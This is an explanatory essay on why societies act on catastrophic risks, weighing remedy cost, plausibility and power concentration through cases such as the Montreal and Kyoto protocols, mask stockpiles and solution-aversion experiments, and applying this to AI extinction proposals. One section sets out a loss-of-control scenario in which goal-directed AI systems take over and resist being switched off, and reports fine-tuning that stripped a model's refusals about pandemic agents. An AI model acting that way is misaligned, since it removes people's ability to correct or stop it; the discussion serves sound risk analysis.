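# How the costs of a response affect whether societies act on catastrophic risks, and what this means for proposals to prevent human extinction from AI

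## What makes a catastrophic risk one that societies act on?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins people on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that an event kills all humans. "Existential risk" includes extinction as well as outcomes that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular entry on lists of such dangers in 2023. That May, some of the field's best-known experts signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

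Societies respond very unevenly to catastrophic risks. In *Which Future?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the world spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids, although large impacts have happened before. Hardly anyone denies that both dangers are real, but belief in a risk is often not enough to make a society act. The society must also be willing to take costly measures against it.

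One explanation is that societies act on a catastrophic risk only if the danger seems plausible and the remedy is affordable and does not give too much power to too few people. Different people argue for each of these conditions.

### Plausibility, cost and power

An earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024), makes the most direct case for plausibility. Nielsen looked at the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the American Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. He concluded that the worse the threat people anticipate, the better they respond. He argues that people have to build that anticipation together, from evidence and argument. All of his examples are successes, though, so they can't show how often people believed in a threat and did nothing.

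Cost helps explain why societies failed to act early on some risks. Asbestos, leaded gasoline and the pesticide DDT all had inventors who meant to help, and early critics had little influence, Nielsen writes, because the benefits seemed too large and the harms too easy to contest. Giving up such benefits is part of a response's containment cost, which also includes money, lost liberty and any harm the response itself does. Richards and colleagues would also count attention, because governments pass only so many laws in a year and researchers can't study every danger at once.

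The worry about power is clearest when the remedy is most extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization very likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. His remedies were policing good enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to hold states to their agreements. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) took the problem seriously but doubted that any benefit could justify these measures. Such policing gives the people who watch power over the people they watch. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) express a similar distrust in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They hold that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who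 control a technology, a warning that applies to companies as much as to regulators.

There is a reason to consider power concentration, a shift of control to fewer actors, separately from other costs. A society is certain to bear the containment cost, whereas the harm from concentrated power depends on what its holders later do with it.

Fire safety meets all three conditions. People have seen fires. The cost is enormous, but it is spread across builders, owners and taxpayers, and much of it is hidden in the price of buildings. Local officials do most of the enforcement, and none of them gains much power from it. Nielsen concedes that many people still dislike the fire code.

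### A decision rule

The conditions fit into one inequality, which is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning plus a term for power. Act when

Δp × L > C + Δq × M

where

- Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe: the probability without the measure minus the probability with it;
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- C is the containment cost;
- Δq is the added probability that somebody abuses the power that the measure concentrates;
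- M is the loss if they do.

The losses and the cost need a common unit, and the probabilities have to cover the same stretch of time.

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage and a measure cuts its probability from 3% to 2%. The measure is then worth 10 units. Running it costs 4 units, and abuse of the new powers would do 300 units of damage. If the measure makes abuse one percentage point more likely, that adds 3 units to the 4. The total of 7 is less than 10, so the measure passes. If it makes abuse three points more likely, the total is 13 and the measure fails, even though the danger it addresses is the same.

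The left side contains the fall in the probability, not the probability itself, so someone who thinks that AI may well kill everyone should still reject a costly remedy that barely changes the odds. The three conditions leave out whether the remedy would work. Nielsen thinks that a plan to outlaw open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and to regulate or even nationalise the rest might gain some time, but probably not much, because any given level of capability quickly becomes cheap. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was huge and expensive in 2020, but four years later many freely available models were far better.

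Dividing both sides by L gives the smallest reduction in risk that justifies the response. This threshold falls as the possible loss grows. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) offers a similar slogan for public debate: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. But the threshold also rises with the cost of the response and the danger of abuse, so it differs between responses. A small chance of catastrophe can justify funding a study, which is cheap and gives nobody much power, but shutting down an industry needs a far stronger case.

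The rule stops working if the loss is infinite. Richards and colleagues compare some arguments about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is endless. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the rule would justify any finite cost. If a permanent tyranny also counts as an infinite loss, both sides of the inequality are infinite and the rule gives no answer. Finite figures avoid this problem, but people then have to argue about which ones to use.

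### What societies do and what they should do

The three conditions can be read as a description or as advice. As a description, they mean that societies act when people find the danger believable and the remedy tolerable, and otherwise don't. The quantities in the rule are then what voters and officials believe them to be, and history and experiments can test the claim. As advice, the conditions concern what societies should do, given the best available estimates. History can improve those estimates, but it can't determine how much liberty a given reduction in risk is worth.

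What a society does about a danger can easily differ from what it ought to do. People may doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy, which psychologists call solution aversion, and a society that behaves this way will turn down measures it ought to take. In a panic, it may accept measures it ought to turn down. In practice, failing to meet any one condition can prevent action, so a remedy people find intolerable fails however grave the danger is, whereas under the inequality a large enough gain outweighs any finite cost.

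Arguments about AI often shift between how societies choose which risks to act on and how they should choose. Richards and colleagues object that people do not actually set priorities by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. That is a fair description, but it does not show that people set priorities well. Richards and colleagues also ask why anyone who finds the risk plausible would not stop all AI research, outlaw the graphics processors that AI runs on, or bomb data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers would want none of this, and conclude that researchers must at some level regard extinction as remote.

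This last step doesn't follow. A researcher could put the risk at 10% and still oppose bombing data centres because it might start a war or barely change the risk. Refusing a remedy is evidence of how someone judges the whole inequality, but only weak evidence of how large they think the danger is. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* addresses only the normative question of whether governments should halt progress or divert public energy over risks that nobody can quantify accurately.

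### Why some researchers think AI could cause extinction

The fear is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a talk he published in April 2025, Nielsen discussed two routes to disaster, loss of control and misuse, and the usual objections to each.

Loss of control means that AI systems with their own goals, and some freedom to act on them, take over more and more of the world and end up using it in ways that humans don't survive. Nielsen argues that there is already money in building such systems, since assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with more freedom to act. People may also be willing to hand over power to them. The Soviet Union did something like this with Dead Hand, a system designed to launch nuclear missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Nielsen compares switching off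 a harmful system to switching off Facebook, which is difficult because too much depends on it and too many powerful interests want it to stay on.

A person who wants to do harm could misuse a capable AI even if the AI never rebels. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people, and by one historian's account the police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million. Such groups have mostly lacked competence, which AI might supply. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one open-weight model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

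Nielsen thinks the best sceptical answer is that societies will cope as they usually have, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, policing the few people who want mass death, and using AI for defence. He replies that this works only if institutions can keep pace with the technology, so much of the dispute about misuse is about whether they can.

Richards and colleagues dispute a different part of the loss-of-control argument. They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI is doing none of these on its own. It needs people to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. Fully automating that work would take a long time, they add, and each big step would give humans a chance to intervene. *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's* replies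 that humans have driven the rhinoceros close to extinction without malice, as a side effect of wanting other things. The comparison shows that malice isn't necessary, but it is a weaker reply to the point about dependence, because humans never needed rhinos to run their infrastructure. Still, an AI's dependence on people would protect them only while it lasted.

### Why plausibility is hard to establish

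Experts still disagree about the danger from AI, including the three who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who also won a Nobel Prize for this work, has suggested that it might be sensible to stop developing such systems any further. Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Yann LeCun has called the discussion "preposterous".

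Money partly explains why people disagree so strongly about AI risk. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points to estimates that quadrillions of dollars are at stake, along with the political power that comes with them. Nielsen finds self-interest too glib as the main explanation, because many worried researchers have given up fortunes and sceptics want to stay alive too. He puts more weight on training, since physicists and chemists have learned how destructive ordinary matter can be and economists mostly haven't. He also recalls that in the early twentieth century the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether humans could warm the climate, because they trusted different simple models. Better models and decades of observation settled that question, but Nielsen judged in 2025 that everyone was still arguing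 about superintelligence from simple models.

There may also be obstacles in the subject itself. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, described three "persuasion paradoxes".

The most convincing case for a danger is a detailed route to it that others can check, but publishing the route makes the danger worse. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would convince people that the danger is real, but would also help someone build the bomb. Nielsen faced this choice when he published the text of his 2026 talk. He left out a section on particular viruses, remarking that critics can call a warning vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them.

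A strong enough argument also changes what people do. If someone around 1940 had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. The more convincing a warning is, the less likely the disaster is to happen, so the warning can later look like a false alarm.

The remaining paradox applies only to superintelligence. If humans can fully describe a route to extinction, then finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so the description can't show what a superhuman system might add. Nielsen grants that we can know some limits in advance, since no system will break the laws of physics.

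In Nielsen's account, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb with specific claims about which materials would split, how a runaway reaction would follow and what American institutions should do. People warning about superintelligence can offer far fewer specifics. The paradoxes explain why proof is missing, but they can't replace it. They would hold just as well if the fears were groundless, as Nielsen says, and a crank could cite them too.

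### The proposals at issue

Proposals to lower the risk from AI differ greatly in what they would cost and whom they would empower. Audits would require AI companies to let outside examiners test their models and inspect their safety practices. Chip controls would restrict or track the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. They are important to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040. Bans would forbid the development of certain systems, such as those above a set level of capability, for a fixed period or indefinitely. State-run research would move the most advanced work from private companies to laboratories run by a government or an international body, much as governments have kept control of nuclear weapons research.

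## Did the price of the remedy decide how past dangers were handled?

Some past responses to danger fit the idea that cost decides whether societies act, but others don't. Governments phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which was cheap, and did much less about greenhouse gases, which looked expensive to cut. But the United States neglected a fairly cheap stockpile of masks before 2020, then within weeks accepted lockdowns that cost vastly more. How much people will pay also depends on whether they can see the harm and whether the people who pay are the ones who benefit.

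### Ozone and climate

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once used to cool refrigerators, clean microchips and propel hairspray. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Nearly every country ratified it, and later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked rich countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States, which had led the push for the Montreal Protocol, never ratified Kyoto.

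Both kinds of gas linger for decades and spread around the world, and no country can fix either problem alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argued that the treaties fared differently mainly because the United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol and lose from the Kyoto Protocol. The table gives the estimates he used for U.S. costs and benefits, in billions of dollars.

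| | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 21 | 3,575 |
| Montreal, United States alone | 21 | 1,373 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 325 | 12 |
| Kyoto, United States alone | 325 | 0 |

The Montreal figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 if nobody acted. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They put the benefit so low because they expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The treaty set modest targets, and none for China, India or other developing countries.

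Sunstein's account is the standard argument that cost decides whether societies act, but in his own figures the benefits of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols differ far more than their costs. Kyoto would have cost the United States about 15 times as much as Montreal, while Montreal's benefits were almost 300 times as large. Kyoto would still have been a bad deal for the United States at Montreal's cost of $21 billion, and Montreal would still have repaid its cost 11 times over at Kyoto's $325 billion. On these figures, Kyoto failed mostly because it would have achieved so little for the country asked to pay the most.

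There are two reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The EPA's analysis gave a lot of weight to future lives, and Sunstein acknowledges that doing the same for climate would raise Kyoto's benefits dramatically. Nordhaus and Boyer also published their estimates in 2000, three years after the Senate had voted 95–0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Sunstein claims only that politicians had a rough sense of how the costs compared with the benefits. They had many cost estimates to choose from, ranging from $70 to $110 a year for the average family in an early Clinton administration analysis to $2,700 in an industry-funded study.

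For ozone, officials had an estimate of the costs and benefits of acting. Four months before the treaty, Thomas Moore (1987) assessed a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut in *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. He estimated that these steps would prevent about 993,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued those lives at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, or roughly $13,000 per death avoided. A further 30% cut would save about 79,000 more lives and also looked worthwhile, though by a smaller margin. Even the industry estimated that a freeze would cost only about $1 billion by 2000.

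Rejecting the treaty wouldn't necessarily have saved American companies that money. After an environmental group sued the EPA, a court ordered the agency to issue a proposal by December 1987 on whether to regulate these chemicals further at home. According to the White House file *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1987), one aim of the negotiations was to avoid rules that bound American firms but not their foreign competitors. For a company like DuPont, the largest CFC producer, the likely alternative to a treaty was regulation that applied only to its home market.

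Comparing the United States with Europe better supports the cost condition, because both faced the same danger with the same science. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, where pumps and other propellants could replace them cheaply. Britain earned a lot of foreign exchange from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries. European leaders called the science speculative and accused the Americans of scaremongering. Once Imperial Chemical Industries saw a market in substitutes, the European Community backed a full phase-out. On climate change the roles reversed, and the United States, which stood to pay the most, wanted to wait for more research.

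Governments were thus least convinced by the science where acting on it would cost them most. Experiments on climate scepticism have tested whether disliking a remedy causes such doubts. But the United States and Europe differed in public concern as well as cost. American shoppers had cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the ban, while most Europeans took little interest.

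Kyoto's targets also closely followed the cost of meeting them. Russia had only to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and its economy had shrunk so much that by 1997 they were already 30% lower. It could sell the difference as permits. Germany promised a cut of 8% when reunification had already cut its emissions by 10%. By 2003 Canada, which had promised a 6% cut, was emitting 24% more than in 1990, and Sunstein expected most members of the European Union to miss their targets. But Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part to the end had complied, nine of them by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Much of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of Eastern European industry and the 2008 recession.

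### Other explanations for the difference

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, denies that cost-benefit analysis decided American policy on ozone. In his account, a coalition of scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA and the State Department secured the treaty despite long resistance from the White House. American manufacturers wanted their European rivals under the same rules, and European opposition weakened after Greens entered the German parliament.

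The dates partly support him. In November 1986, about six months before Moore's memo, the State Department had set out the American objectives, including eventual cuts of up to 95%. But the policy was still in danger in May 1987. Several cabinet agencies had asked for a review, and the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library holds a plea from one White House office not to change course so late. Sunstein quotes a participant who described the economists' study as a major break. The low price seems to have protected a policy that other people had already put in place for other reasons.

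Historians also disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs existed when governments signed. Sunstein thinks that progress on substitutes helped persuade American companies in 1986. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that this is a myth. DuPont had reported in 1979 that alternatives were possible in principle, but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop. DuPont and its competitors then dropped the research when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 they were prepared to accept something like a freeze, but they protested furiously against a 50% cut. Parson says the main technical advances came from early 1988 onwards.

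The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two explanations. She counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Both counts were flat until 1987. The treaty then raised patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%, although an alternative method gave increases of 135% and 180%. Patents climbed gradually over several years, as they would if the research had only just begun. Companies that had been hiding a breakthrough would probably have rushed to patent it as soon as governments signed.

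This weakens the simple version of the cost condition, in which societies look at a remedy's price and decide whether to act. Some cuts were cheap from the start, since firms could recycle CFCs and stop wasting them. But refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals, and in 1987 nobody knew what those would cost. Dugoua concludes that governments sign when they expect the cost to be low, and that a binding agreement can then lower it further. Not all the estimates fell. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, estimated that a full phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American cooling equipment alone. That is at least twice the EPA's estimate for the whole of the original treaty, which was a much less strict policy, but the phase-out still went ahead.

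Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, puts more weight on the nature of the two problems. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and governments could picture success as a world without CFCs. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, farms, cars and houses everywhere, so far more people can block a policy, and experts don't agree on what level is safe. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) argued in his reply to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change at all. If he is right, the estimate of Kyoto's cost was close to guesswork. Sunstein's explanation could still hold, because it requires only that senators believed the estimate.

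Ozone loss was also easier to picture than climate change. People already feared skin cancer, and GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, cited an EPA estimate of 178 million cases among Americans born by 2075. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and the "ozone hole" became front-page news, while climate change has had no comparable single discovery.

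A cheaper climate treaty would still have offered the biggest emitters little benefit. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9% of its national income and Africa 3.9%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%. The United States and China produced about 35% of the world's carbon dioxide in 2000. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries had the most to gain from protecting the ozone layer and could afford to pay others to join. The most likely victims of climate change are too poor to pay the big emitters to stop. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan (2008), both then at the Congressional Budget Office, agreed with Sunstein that a worldwide carbon tax or trading scheme would lower the total cost, but doubted that it would do much to change which countries benefit.

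### Cheap remedies, adopted and neglected

Looking for dangerous asteroids is very cheap relative to national budgets. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, the size that could threaten civilisation, and astronomers had done so by 2011. In 2005 Congress asked for 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020. Astronomers had found fewer than half by then, and the space telescope that should find most of the rest will cost more than $1 billion and has still not launched. So governments did the cheapest and most valuable part first and were slow to do the rest, much as the cost condition would predict.

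Pandemic preparedness looks like the same kind of bargain, yet governments neglected it. According to the essay *On AI Doom*, the United States ranked first in the world for preparedness in 2019, but it had only about 12 million usable N95 masks and would need an estimated 3.5 billion in a respiratory outbreak. Filling the gap would have cost perhaps $2 billion. Officials at the national stockpile asked for only $1 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines, and Congress gave them $700 million.

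According to the essay, people judge a danger by how easily they can imagine it. The stockpile's director remembered the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, but no serving politician had lived through anything like the influenza pandemic of 1918. This can't be the full explanation, because nobody alive has seen a large asteroid destroy a city either. The kind of task may matter too. One agency can finish an asteroid survey and announce the result. Masks expire, so someone has to defend the spending every year, with nothing to show for it unless disaster strikes.

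### Expensive remedies that people accepted

By late April 2020 about half the world's population was under orders to stay at home. American output fell by about 2% that year, or more than $400 billion. A stockpile of masks would have paid for itself if it had prevented even half a percent of that loss. The United States had turned down that cheap measure, but a few months later it accepted expensive stay-at-home orders against the same kind of danger, after people had watched hospitals fill up.

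Lockdown orders caused only part of the damage. In 2020 the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare neighbouring American areas with different rules. They found that visits to businesses had fallen by 60 percentage points, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. Most people stayed at home because they were afraid. Lockdowns are therefore weaker evidence that governments will impose huge costs on unwilling populations, but good evidence of what people will put up with once they see a danger clearly.

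American mobilisation in the Second World War shows the same jump. In August 1941, with Germany in control of most of Europe, the House of Representatives passed an extension of the military draft by a single vote. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, and within months the government had stopped the production of civilian cars. Military spending rose from under 2% of national output in 1940 to more than a third by 1944. Not mobilising had also come to look worse, since people could now imagine what they would lose in a defeat.

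Wartime planning and lockdowns also gave governments sweeping powers. Most people expected those powers to end with the emergency, whereas the Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed a permanent international authority for nuclear energy.

Societies will sometimes pay a lot to prevent a disaster before one has happened. *On AI Doom* cites estimates of $300 billion to $600 billion for repairing computers before 2000, when many programs would have misread the date. No such failure had ever happened on that scale, but an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch it go wrong. A demonstration like this can apparently help persuade people to act, as a catastrophe would. Each company that paid for repairs was also protecting its own business.

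Fire safety shows that societies can bear large costs for generations. Nielsen's figure of more than $300 billion a year comes from an estimate of the total cost of fire in the United States, including damage, so spending on safety alone is somewhat lower. Even so, the whole expected cost of Kyoto to the United States, adjusted for inflation, equals only about two years of that total. Much of what Americans pay for fire safety is hidden in the price of buildings, so hardly anyone sees the full amount. Nobody could have hidden Kyoto's costs that way, because industry was paying for studies of what each household would lose.

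Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when harm is quick and customers can tell who caused it. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger about fiftyfold in 50 years under these conditions. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear or falls on people other than the customer. Fire safety depends partly on laws because a careless owner can burn down the neighbours' houses. People accept those laws because a fire is easy to see and its cause is often easy to find. Markets also handle greenhouse gases badly, because the harm falls on strangers and is spread over decades.

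### Scientists who restrained themselves

In two cases, researchers agreed to limits on their own work before anyone had been hurt. The first concerned recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, while keeping a few experiments off limits.

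The scientists gave up about seven months of some of the most exciting work in biology, and then had to pay for safer laboratories. *On AI Doom* points out that few of the scientists feared anything like extinction, and that they relaxed the limits as they came to think the risks were lower. A short pause with a review at the end is much easier to accept than an open-ended ban.

The second case, mirror bacteria, is closer to an extinction risk. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working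 towards mirror cells, warned of this in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe.

They gave up a scientific goal that was probably at least a decade away. They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They sacrificed little, since most of the foreseeable benefits were still possible.

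The public was as unaware of the danger from mirror bacteria as it was of the missing stockpile of masks, and both remedies were cheap. But the people who understood the danger from mirror bacteria could stop the work themselves, whereas epidemiologists had to persuade a legislature. Neither the mirror bacteria biologists nor the recombinant DNA biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had an industry against them. Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, and nobody yet makes money from mirror bacteria.

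## Do people doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy?

On both ozone and climate change, the governments that expected the highest costs also expressed the most doubt about the science. This doesn't prove that the cost caused the doubt. Officials may have been honestly unsure, or they may have believed the scientists in private and used uncertainty as an excuse. Psychologists can test this more directly by describing the same danger to randomly chosen groups and changing only the remedy. In several such experiments, people took a danger less seriously when they disliked the proposed remedy. But the original experiments were small, and a much larger one on a related bias found no effect. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment about AI.

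### Refusing to pay and refusing to believe

Solution aversion is the mistake of lowering one's estimate of a danger because the remedy has serious drawbacks. Under the decision rule, those drawbacks are a reason not to act, but they don't change how likely the catastrophe is. A telescope going over budget, for example, doesn't make an asteroid less likely to hit the Earth.

Doubting a danger because they dislike the remedy can lead people to reject a better remedy later, even if they were right to reject the first one. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a 1,000-unit catastrophe from 3% to 2%, which is worth 10 units, but would cost 14. A careful person rejects it but still believes the chance is 3%. Someone with solution aversion rejects it and decides the chance was only ever 0.3%. Then somebody proposes another measure that also removes a third of the risk but costs only 2 units.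 The careful person accepts it because it is worth 10 units, while the other person refuses it because they think it is worth only 1.

Solution aversion changes what people believe about a danger, but other reactions can look like it. When a remedy is expensive, people should want more evidence before they pay for it, as long as they don't treat their own reluctance as evidence. They should also be warier of a warning from someone who sells the remedy. A politician who accepts the science in private but denies it in public is lying, which isn't solution aversion because the politician's beliefs haven't changed.

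### The original experiments

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies, three on why American Republicans doubt environmental science and one on crime. In the first, a survey, people who expected climate policies to hurt the economy were also more sceptical about climate change. This by itself is weak evidence that dislike of the policies caused the scepticism, since anyone who thinks a danger is imaginary will naturally think money spent on it is wasted.

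In the second study, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market remedy based on new green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* reports that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

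Press accounts differ on the percentages. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives 17% and 64%, which apparently come from another measure in the same experiment. The direction is the same, but the gap is 47 points instead of 33, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on which measure one quotes.

In the third study, which was about air pollution that damages the lungs, participants who believed most strongly in free markets were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings when the proposed policies fit that belief. Party membership can't explain this difference, because all the participants were Republicans.

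For the fourth study, Campbell and Kay chose a danger that liberals might want to deny. Participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. This is in some ways the clearest of the four results, because a proposal can't change how many break-ins already happen, whereas a forecast of future warming might depend on what people expect governments to do.

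The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. If half of the people in the climate experiment were Republicans, only 30 to 47 Republicans read each version, so the 33-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Campbell and Kay called for larger samples. Findings that a message changes the views of one party's supporters but not the other's have also often proved fragile when other researchers re-analysed the data.

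Even if the gap is real, the reason for it is unclear. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may discount the forecast because they suspect an activist picked it, which would be a judgement about the source, and possibly a fair one. Comparing two remedies also can't show which of them changed people's beliefs. Regulation may have made Republicans doubt the forecast, or the prospect of a market in green technology may have made them readier to believe it.

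### Follow-up studies

The idea has since held up on other subjects. *Scientific skepticism and inequality* (Ponce de Leon, Wingrove and Kay, 2020) found that Republicans accepted research on the social harms of inequality less than Democrats did, and that the gap was related to Republicans' distaste for the policies they assumed would follow. When the experimenters described likely policies that clashed less with Republican beliefs, Republicans became less sceptical of the same findings. But the effect had limits, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, was another cause of denial.

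The most ambitious follow-up, *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), starts with issues that don't divide the parties. In four experiments, people split along party lines over how much these issues mattered once liberal or conservative remedies were attached to them. This is better evidence than a comparison of two remedies, because there was no partisan gap beforehand. However, the experiments measured how important or concerning people found an issue, and how much attention they thought it deserved. A problem with a good remedy arguably deserves more attention than a hopeless one, so people could change their answers without changing their minds about the facts.

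Kay co-wrote the original paper and both follow-ups. There seems to be no meta-analysis of solution aversion. A large replication of the climate experiment by an independent team would be more useful than another study extending the idea to a new topic.

### Party loyalty and self-interest

Action on climate change can stall for reasons other than dislike of the remedy. In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018), Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman surveyed more than 1,000 Americans in 2014 and again in 2016. They asked whether climate change was happening, whether humans were largely responsible, whether it was dangerous and whether cutting emissions would help. By their count, 70% of Republicans and 93% of Democrats believed in climate change in 2014, and 63% and 89% did in 2016.

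Anyone whose average answer was even slightly above neutral counted as a believer. Republicans agreed only weakly, averaging about 0.7 on a scale from −3 to 3. Still, most of them didn't deny the danger, so denial can't be the whole reason their party opposed climate policy.

In 2014 Van Boven and his colleagues also ran an experiment. Respondents read about one of two policies: a cap on emissions with tradable permits, or a carbon tax whose revenue would pay for cuts in other taxes. The researchers told some of them that Democrats in Congress had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and told others the reverse. The average levels of support, on the same scale from −3 to 3, were:

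| | Own party proposed it | Other party proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | 0.67 | −0.07 |

People on both sides thus cared a lot about who proposed the policy, and less than one might expect about its content. Conservative thinkers had designed the tax swap to appeal to people who dislike big government, yet Republicans didn't prefer it to the permit scheme any more strongly than Democrats did. If a dislike of regulation were the main obstacle, Republicans should have preferred it more strongly. But the two policies are fairly similar, since both put a price on carbon, and the policies in Campbell and Kay's experiment differed much more.

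This suggests another explanation for the original climate result. A carbon tax may put Republicans off because it sounds like something Democrats want. Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, said he dismissed climate change for six years just because Al Gore believed in it, without looking into the science. He later changed his mind, proposed a carbon tax of his own, and lost his party's primary in 2010.

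The experiment can't test solution aversion directly, because respondents stated their beliefs before they read about any policy. The psychologist Elke Weber objected that the paper understated the role of climate scepticism, and Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) replied with figures that somewhat support her. Belief in climate change accounted for about 35% of the variation in support for the policies, and whether the respondent's own party had proposed the policy accounted for only about 4% of what remained. They also conceded that opposition to climate policy might reduce belief in climate change, as Campbell and Kay had suggested.

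The same uncertainty affects research on politicians. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* finds that in eight countries, politicians' views on climate policy are closely correlated with whether they think humans are causing the warming. The paper treats belief as a link between ideology and policy, and recommends building consensus on the science. But the same pattern would appear if politicians came to doubt the science because they disliked the policies, and in that case more evidence might not help much.

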